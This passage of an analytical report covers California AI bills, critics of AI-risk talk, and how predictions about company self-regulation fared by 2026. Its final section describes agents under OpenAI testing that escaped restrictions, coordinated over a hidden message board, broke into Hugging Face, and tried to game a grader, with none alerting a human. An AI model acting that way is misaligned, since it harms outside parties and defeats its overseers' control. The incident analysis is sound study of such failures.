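Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He thought the cost and size of a model were the wrong test, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any law should follow from "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

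Newsom did not dismiss the danger. He disagreed with those who thought there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Taken at face value, his first objection is an argument for a broader law against catastrophe. It is hard to tell how much the objections mattered to him, because he opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

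Newsom then convened experts to advise on a replacement. Their 2025 report used the history of tobacco and oil companies' climate research to argue that AI companies should disclose what they know about risks. Oreskes and Conway had written this kind of history, so critical scholarship about experts and industry also helped the case for regulation. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement but kept published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The state Senate had passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

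### Whom the opponents cited

The opponents' footnotes are the most direct evidence of scholarly influence. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat, cite the critics most clearly in their letter of 19 August to the speaker of the state Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024).

| Document | Main objections | Research cited |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren, 7 August | Hypothetical risks, immature tests, harm to open models and the economy | A paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues |
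| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Immature science, harm to open models and competition, a matter for Congress | Emily Bender, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, and a statistical critique of claims about sudden new abilities |
| NetChoice and others, August | Theoretical harms, vague rules, costs to business | One study of language models |
| Newsom, 29 September | The wrong test of danger, too little evidence | None |

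Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had testified at a hearing of Lofgren's committee in October 2023. In *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender* (2023), she called talk of malevolent thinking machines "a deflection and a distraction". She argued that it located the harm in the technology instead of in people's choices, and that it drew attention from harms that were already occurring. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that her testimony "directly contradicted many of the assumptions underpinning SB 1047".

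They cited Raji and Dobbe for the claim that AI safety researchers disagree about basic definitions. But Raji and Dobbe had argued in 2020 that safety research needed a broader account of how systems fail in use, including the people and institutions around them. Their paper supports widening safety rules more than it supports delaying them.

Three of the four documents therefore cite researchers who had questioned claims about AI's dangers, though none cites an STS scholar such as Jasanoff, Stirling or Wynne. Bender also wanted more regulation, and had asked Congress to make companies disclose when they use automation and what data they train it on, to make someone accountable for every output, and to give people a remedy when a system harms them. Lofgren and Eshoo's footnote leaves this out, although Lofgren supported rules against demonstrated harms.

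### Influence or coincidence

Business groups had their own motives, and their behaviour doesn't fit the idea that critics had persuaded them. Someone convinced by Bender would have supported bills on discrimination and deepfakes, but Wiener wrote that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of those bills. One of the bills, which would have required companies to assess the software they use to make decisions about people, died in the legislature that August.

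Lofgren's case is harder to judge. She raised the "hypothetical" objection on 7 August without citing Bender, whose name appeared twelve days later. This might mean that her staff looked for support after she had made up her mind, but they had already heard Bender's testimony ten months earlier. Her objections to the treatment of open models, the immature tests and the economic cost did not depend on that testimony.

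If the critics had any effect, they probably made opposition to the bill respectable among Democrats. CalChamber's (2024) campaign against the bill repeated Lofgren's phrase about hypothetical risks, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her letter in its own letter to Newsom. A Democratic governor can more easily side with a fellow Democrat who worries about discrimination than with a business lobby. But this is a guess about Newsom's reasoning, and he cited neither Lofgren nor the scholars.

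A researcher could get better evidence from the committee's Democratic staff, to whom Lofgren and Eshoo credited much of their conclusion. The researcher could ask them when they settled on their objections and who suggested the footnotes. Bender did not supply any objection that already appears in drafts from before October 2023, but she probably supplied any that first appears in the notes on her testimony.

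An experiment could test whether such citations persuade anyone. Researchers would give three groups of legislative staff the same letter, citing either a critic who favours regulation, an industry economist or nobody, and ask how they would advise their legislator to vote. The worry about respectability would be supported only if the letter citing the critic changed more minds than the one citing the economist.

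Comparing SB 1047 with SB 53 is less helpful. SB 53 passed in 2025 while critics of AI risk were still making their case, but it also demanded much less of companies. The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to one in 2024, so its opponents had not persuaded most senators either.

The comparison with tobacco also has a limit. The companies in *Merchants of Doubt* contested findings that independent scientists, and often the companies' own, had established. No comparable finding exists for extinction by AI, so a person can doubt it honestly. The estimates of the experts and superforecasters in 2022 differed by a factor of eight. The comparison fits better where a company tells its engineers one thing and legislators another. Wiener noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their own models. OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic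 concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

### Washington and London

JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 went much further than Newsom's veto. He mocked "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. He also insisted that AI stay free of "ideological bias", a label the Trump administration applied to much of the fairness work that critics such as Bender want.

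Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Ten months earlier, Lofgren had applied the word "demonstrable" to discrimination and misinformation, and had cited the lack of evidence that models caused mass casualties.

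These changes are poor evidence that the critics influenced governments. An official persuaded that talk of extinction distracts from present harms would have kept the institute's work on bias and dropped its work on speculative dangers. Both governments instead dropped the word "safety" and much of what the critics cared about, and kept their work on weapons risks.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the most direct attack in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

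Critics had made a similar charge, that warnings of extinction serve the companies that issue them, but Sacks had sources closer to his own charge. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit, and in 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. The charge against Anthropic can also be partly checked. The company had endorsed SB 53, but most of that law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, which includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every start-up.

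In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which critics focused on AI's present harms had supported. By then people worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe had the same opponent. The administration was also inconsistent about the danger. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of the company's newest models, which is hard to explain if the company's warnings were only a sales strategy.

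### Whether critics should hold back

One reply to the worry is that exempting a risk from criticism weakens the case for taking it seriously. Climate science gained when Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted the temperature records, reanalysed them with money partly from a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2011 his team confirmed the warming, and a year later he concluded that people had caused almost all of it. Suppose a minister relies on Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the existential risk from AI, then learns from a lobbyist that it is largely a philosopher's personal judgement. She will trust the next estimate less than if a friendly critic had told her first.

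The other reply is that scholars are responsible for the foreseeable uses of their work. After the tobacco and climate controversies, they should expect industries to quote academic doubts. This responsibility doesn't require silence, and it applies only if the doubts are wrong or go beyond the evidence. Bender thought the scenarios were imaginary, so she could consistently regard the defeat of a bill aimed at them as no great loss. Lofgren and Eshoo did not misrepresent her on that point.

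She can fairly be held responsible for the strength of her claim. Her testimony explains why ChatGPT gives an illusion of understanding, but not why a system without understanding could never help somebody build a weapon or do damage while acting on its own. Saying that nobody has shown such harm to be likely would have been easier to defend than calling it "imaginary", and less useful to opponents of the bill.

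Critics can also make their work harder for lobbyists to quote selectively by putting claims about evidence and legitimacy in the same paragraph. The opponents of SB 1047 borrowed the criticism that evidence for catastrophe is weak, which is a claim about an analytic gap. The legitimacy claim, that a company has no right to impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, was not useful to them because it supports outside audits.

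### Vinsel's warning

Lee Vinsel, an STS scholar at Virginia Tech, worried about the opposite mistake. In a 2021 essay, "You're Doing It Wrong", he complained that many critics accept a company's sales claims and present the promised benefits as dangers. If an advertising firm boasts that its software can control what people buy, the critic warns that it can control what people think, and neither checks whether it works. Vinsel called this "criti-hype". He thought academics had an incentive to do it because technologies that seem important attract grants and attention.

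Critics can help an industry by exaggerating what its products can do as well as by playing down their dangers. Dominic Leggett's "corporate market machine", which Bareis and colleagues praised, is a good example of the exaggeration. Warnings of extinction can have the same effect when they rest on a company's account of what its next model will do.

Vinsel's remedy is to find out what the technology actually does. Turning this into a rule of discounting every large claim would be a mistake, because some come true. Bender compared using ChatGPT to playing with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question. Less than two years later, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

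## Company promises since 2022: predictions checked against events

Vinsel wanted critics to check companies' claims about technology, and readers can check critics' claims about AI companies in the same way. Since 2022, STS scholars, campaigners and others have predicted what would happen if companies warned of extinction and wrote their own safety rules. By early October 2026, enough had happened to check four of these predictions.

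### Who predicted what

A prediction counts only if its author published it before the events that test it. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, rated the chances of a real moratorium on AI training as "slim to none", but they were discussing a March 2023 letter that companies had already ignored, so their remark counts only for later pauses. Critics tend to write in the present tense, so it seems fair to read their complaints as predictions that the behavior they criticize will continue.

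The oldest claim is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, reports that experts worried stories about superintelligence might draw attention from more pressing issues. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's existential-risk centre, disagreed in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the larger a possible harm is, the less evidence we should need before looking into it. Jack Stilgoe, the STS scholar in this group, wrote *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* (2023) before the Bletchley summit. In it he called science-fiction scenarios a "displacement activity" and feared that governments would end up regulating an imaginary technology.

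Blue and Hogan, who draw heavily on STS but work outside it, made the second claim, that warnings win companies legitimacy and friendly rules. Müller and Spielkamp made a similar claim before the summer of 2026 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argued that companies can look responsible by doing safety research while they avoid answering for more immediate harms. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), the STS scholar Benjamin Hurlbut made the subtler prediction that scientists who regulate themselves gain the public's acquiescence in the short run but later face distrust.

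The third claim is that self-regulation won't bind anyone. Stilgoe argued this about AI principles. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, argued it more generally in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They found that voluntary moratoria had "rarely, if ever, proven sufficient".

The fourth is that talk of an inevitable AI race helps produce one. *Against the new space race* (2022), by the science and technology policy scholar Inga Ulnicane, challenged the assumptions behind such talk. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, later called the idea of an arms race with China "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

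| Prediction | Published by | STS scholars among them | Score in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction talk will distract from present harms | *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Stilgoe | Stilgoe | Failed |
| Warnings will win companies legitimacy and friendly rules | Blue and Hogan, Hurlbut, Müller and Spielkamp | Hurlbut | Partly borne out |
| Self-regulation modelled on Asilomar will not bind | Stilgoe, Aidinoff and Kaiser | Stilgoe, Kaiser | Borne out |
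| Talk of an inevitable race will help to produce one | *Against the new space race*, Harding | None | Untestable |

### Distraction from present harms

The best evidence on distraction is still the survey experiment in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran it in three rounds between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited online.

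Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

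In the first and third rounds, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction claim were right, those headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of present harms. The table shows how much these ratings changed compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
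|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened, 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, and the sixth is a drop of 0.42 in May. That drop is the experiment's strongest result for the distraction claim, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it didn't recur in June with a larger sample. Averaging the two rounds by sample size gives a drop of about 0.09 on a ten-point scale. This figure is rough because participants rated one statement about present harms in May and several in June.

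*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the result. Its author noted that Hoes had called the existential worries "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had probably ran against her result.

The experiment's participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, so it can't show what years of coverage might do. It also doesn't test governments and editors, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Evidence about institutions has to come from the record of what they have done.

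The record on laws doesn't favour the claim. Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting rules for large models, but it also told agencies to tackle discrimination by software in housing and hiring. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. The European Union did postpone its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the earliest. But the same amendment added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Commission had defended the delay on grounds of competitiveness, citing late technical standards and costs to business, not extinction risk.

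The media are harder to judge. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines which found that alarmist coverage of AI often took up existential themes, but a large amount of such coverage doesn't show that it replaced other stories about AI. ChatGPT brought far more coverage of AI in general, so stories about extinction and stories about bias could both have increased. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same objection to the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. A researcher could settle the media question by counting articles on biased software each month and checking whether the number fell when extinction was in the news.

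The evidence from funding is mixed. Stilgoe himself was helping to lead a £31 million British programme on responsible AI, which a minister announced two weeks after the extinction statement. The government promised more, £100 million, to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, but it did so in April 2023, before the statement, and largely to build up British AI.

The Bletchley summit is the strongest evidence against counting this prediction as failed. As Stilgoe had feared, governments there spent much less time on biased decisions and lost jobs than on the most powerful models. However, the House of Lords later concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Legislators continued to deal with present harms after the summit.

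### Legitimacy and friendly rules

The rules have been friendly to companies. In July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, seven of them agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it has no legal force.

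Warnings also gave some executives a level of access to governments that few industries have. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026. Governments have an obvious reason to consult an executive who says his product could endanger everyone, and he is then present when they discuss what to do.

If the warnings had won the friendly rules, we would expect companies that issued them to get better treatment than companies that didn't. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement and those of Meta and Nvidia did not, but all five companies signed the same accord in 2026. Earlier that month, according to Axios, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, so he was hardly rewarding people for fearing it. Anthropic, which warned most persistently,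 had the worst relations with his administration, as Sacks's attack and the order of June 2026 showed.

The warnings also led to rules that companies had reason to dislike. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the binding American laws on catastrophic risk, exist largely because legislators took such warnings seriously. The European Union placed extra duties on developers of models that might pose "systemic" risks. Some companies lobbied against such laws after signing the statement, which fits the critics' suspicion that companies give up nothing by signing a general warning, but the lobbying did not always succeed.

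The strongest evidence for scoring the prediction higher comes from September 2026. Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, Altman agreed with it, and OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. Within three weeks, the government responded with an agreement under which the companies police themselves. This closely fits the critics' prediction that warnings would end in self-regulation. However, OpenAI had asked for a binding national law, although such a law might have suited it by replacing stricter state laws.

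Hurlbut's version fits the record best. The companies gained considerable trust from officials in 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 some of it was turning into suspicion. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies. But the distrust followed accidents, and might have come even if no executive had mentioned extinction.

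### Asilomar, and whether promises bind

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers and entrepreneurs at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had met in 1975, and published 23 principles for AI. Stilgoe said the principles were weak and speculative and had done little to make the technology more ethical. He objected that the people the rules would govern had set the agenda, as in 1975.

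The original Asilomar conference is better evidence for self-regulation than this comparison suggests. Grace (2015) studied it for MIRI in *The Asilomar Conference* to learn whether people preparing for advanced AI could copy it. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a voluntary halt to experiments, which held until the conference seven months later, although some scientists disagreed. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, then required its grantees to follow safety guidelines based on the conference's recommendations. Laboratories it didn't fund followed them voluntarily. Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza (2025), in *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science*, still cite Asilomar as confirming the value of self-regulation.

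Aidinoff and Kaiser think this account leaves out the most important part. On the evening the guidelines came out in June 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the experiments at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, and the city threatened a complete ban if it couldn't agree on rules. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring inspections and a biohazards committee. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently didn't drive the work away.

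Jasanoff, Hurlbut and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha raised a different objection in "CRISPR Democracy," a 2015 article on human gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They argued that American biologists had used self-regulation, very successfully, to head off legislation. On their account, the scientists kept their promises but had chosen which promises to make. The scientists considered accidental laboratory leaks but not the deliberate release of modified crops, which later caused a bitter worldwide dispute. This objection concerns legitimacy and would hold even if every laboratory had obeyed the rules.

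A voluntary halt can work under some conditions. In 1974 the field was small, most of the money was public, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Berg doubted that the model would work in a commercial field, and Blue and Hogan quote his 2008 warning that once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Asilomar participants had reached much the same view at a reunion in 2000. Companies had been competing in AI for years by the time anybody proposed a pause.

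The Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in an open letter on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter has gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Blue and Hogan criticise the letter for leaving industry in charge, but they overlook that its signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't act quickly.

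That summer, companies promised at the White House to test models before release, protect them from theft and report on their limits, among other things. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public record of 16 companies that had made the commitments. The average score was a little over half. For protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't describe, but then nobody outside could tell whether they were keeping the promise.

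At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further and agreed to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Most had published a framework by the deadline in February 2025. But each company set its own limits and could change them. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

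The clearest test was Anthropic's September 2023 commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause for this reason if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A promise to pause only with such a lead doesn't constrain a company much. Anthropic could fairly reply that it changed the policy openly, and that pausing alone might hand the lead to a less careful company. That may be correct, but making this argument means accepting what the critics had said about voluntary promises in a competitive industry.

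The strongest counterevidence is that companies did pause some work in 2026. In August OpenAI told Reuters that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyberattack capability in its unreleased model, Astra, and stopped internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It also suspended some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

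These pauses cost money, and critics who thought no company would ever stop were wrong. But the pauses differ from the 1974 moratorium in ways that support the prediction. The biologists all stopped together, before anyone had been hurt. Each AI company stopped on its own and decided for itself when to resume, and the main pauses came after its systems had already caused trouble. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its large training run. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

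Pressure from employees may matter more than the companies' written policies. In July 2026, before the pauses, staff issued a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei's September essay had nearly the same title, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The resemblance doesn't prove that the staff changed his mind, but companies compete hard for researchers and can't easily ignore them. Berg's committee had similar power in 1974 because its members were among those whose work the moratorium would stop.

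The accord of September 2026 is too recent to judge. It would start to look binding if an outside auditor reported a serious failing and a company delayed a model because of it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but unless Congress gives such a body legal powers, the companies can still leave the accord without penalty.

### A race that people talk into being

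AI companies and governments are clearly competing. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its national plan "Winning the AI Race", which The Strategist's *Collaboration, not competition, should shape AI governance* criticised for treating AI as a contest that only one side can win. The prediction concerns whether talk of a race made the competition worse, which is much harder to establish.

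In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. Restraint can also be misread. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some journals to hold back papers on nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as a sign that nuclear weapons were feasible, and pressed Moscow harder to take them seriously.

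In 2013, long before ChatGPT, the existential-risk researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of how such a race could become dangerous. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much a team minds losing, and at 1 a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

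When the teams know one another's skill, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, because any more would give the second team a reason to skimp on safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

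The numbers are only illustrative, but the model shows how talk could affect safety even when the technology and the teams stay the same. Officials who persuade people that a Chinese victory would be catastrophic raise enmity, so the leader can take fewer precautions without risking its lead. In the model, as later in Anthropic's new policy, safety depends on the size of the lead.

Companies may cut corners because they have competitors, regardless of any story told about the competition. Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's clause about rivals both refer to competitors, but neither shows whether executives were reacting to what competitors were doing or to a story about what they would inevitably do. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that the story leads Western policymakers to overlook cooperation that already exists, which is a more modest claim, and easier to support,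 than that it led companies to loosen their promises. Minutes of the meetings where companies made those changes could show which explanation is right, but nobody outside the companies has them.

Trump said in September 2026 that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. In the same week, after he had met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments. This is some evidence that talk of a race does not reliably stop rivals from cooperating.

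### What AI safety researchers had predicted

Members of the AI safety community had made some of the same predictions, occasionally earlier than their critics. In July 2022 Adam Scholl wrote on LessWrong about "safetywashing", which he compared to oil companies advertising their nature reserves. He worried that AI companies would use the language of safety to improve their image while continuing to build dangerous systems. Müller and Spielkamp later made a similar argument, although they want less work on extinction and Scholl wanted more.

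Some people worried about existential risk also doubted that companies would keep their promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought a six-month pause asked for too little, and he called for an indefinite worldwide halt enforced by governments. In May 2024 Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members with ties to effective altruism, wrote in *The Economist* that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They had taken part in the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, which failed within days because investors and most of the staff backed him. They had closer experience than any of the scholars, and they made their forecast almost two years before Anthropic changed its policy.

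In 2018 the existential-risk researcher Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could by itself encourage companies to cut corners on safety. But part of the existential-risk community also spread such talk. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a widely read series of essays arguing that the United States must reach superintelligence before China.

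The community's most optimistic prediction came from Anthropic, whose leaders expected a "race to the top" in which a careful company at the frontier would push others to match its standards. This seemed to work for a while. OpenAI published a similar safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed five months after that. The same competition later gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to loosen their commitments. In September 2026 Altman again matched Amodei, this time by pledging to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI. Those evaluators may see more than any previous auditor, but the companies can still ask them to leave.

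## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: loss of control or failure of organisation?

Several of the pauses in 2026 followed an accident. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, without being told to. AI safety researchers had long warned that a system might pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended, and could now point to a case. Sociologists who study accidents would first ask how OpenAI ran its test.

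### Nine weeks of warnings

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on what went wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

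OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available. They copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face said the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

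The agents were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but their messages show that they expected a grader to read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

The attack came nine weeks after the first attempt by an agent to get around the restrictions, during a training run on 8 May.

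| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | Staff on call traced an alert to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found |
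| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated a new alert, linked it to Hugging Face and stopped the test |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was safe.

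### Perrow and Vaughan on accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve stuck open, but its control-room light went out because the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut the flow of emergency cooling water when the reactor needed more. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some systems will produce such accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways operators can't foresee or quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with too little slack for anyone to intervene. By "normal" he meant built into the system, not frequent. He warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

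Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster describes a slower process, which she called the normalisation of deviance. NASA's engineers had expected no damage to the rocket seals. When they found some in 1981, they judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made further damage seem more ordinary, until the shuttle was lost in January 1986. In Vaughan's account, managers were under pressure to launch but followed NASA's procedures, through which the damage had come to seem routine. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. She also wrote about "structural secrecy", meaning that the division of work in a large organisation keeps people from seeing what others know.

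Perrow's theory fits the last few days of the Hugging Face breach. The agents went from running code on one of the company's machines to controlling several groups of them in under 13 hours, and they combined flaws in several companies' systems with passwords left exposed online. The theory fits the preceding weeks badly because OpenAI had time to stop.

Vaughan's account fits those weeks better. A test of hacking ability produces alerts that look like hacking, so the alert of 27 June was easy to explain away. OpenAI's staff also had a familiar name for agents that cheat, "reward hacking", which means finding an unintended way to score well. The technical report describes it as a common problem and says the company had patched the vast majority of cases it had seen. People who patch cheating all the time may stop treating it as a sign of danger. But NASA had five years and 24 flights to get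 used to the damage, while OpenAI had weeks. Its report also says that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its importance in early July. People can't come to accept a danger they haven't heard of, so this is closer to structural secrecy.

### Evidence about the agents

The agents were instructed to use one particular flaw in each task and warned that any other method would fail. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One declined to take part for that reason. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have meant deceiving a real person. But of the agents active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents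 considered alerting a human and that none tried.

One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This sounds like the normalisation of deviance. The important difference is that Vaughan's engineers had convinced themselves that the damage was acceptable by their own rules, while this agent broke a rule it had just stated.

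Training seems to have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model and found that the agents had probed their environment for forbidden tools increasingly often. Sometimes this worked and earned them a reward. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report notes that the company blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security.

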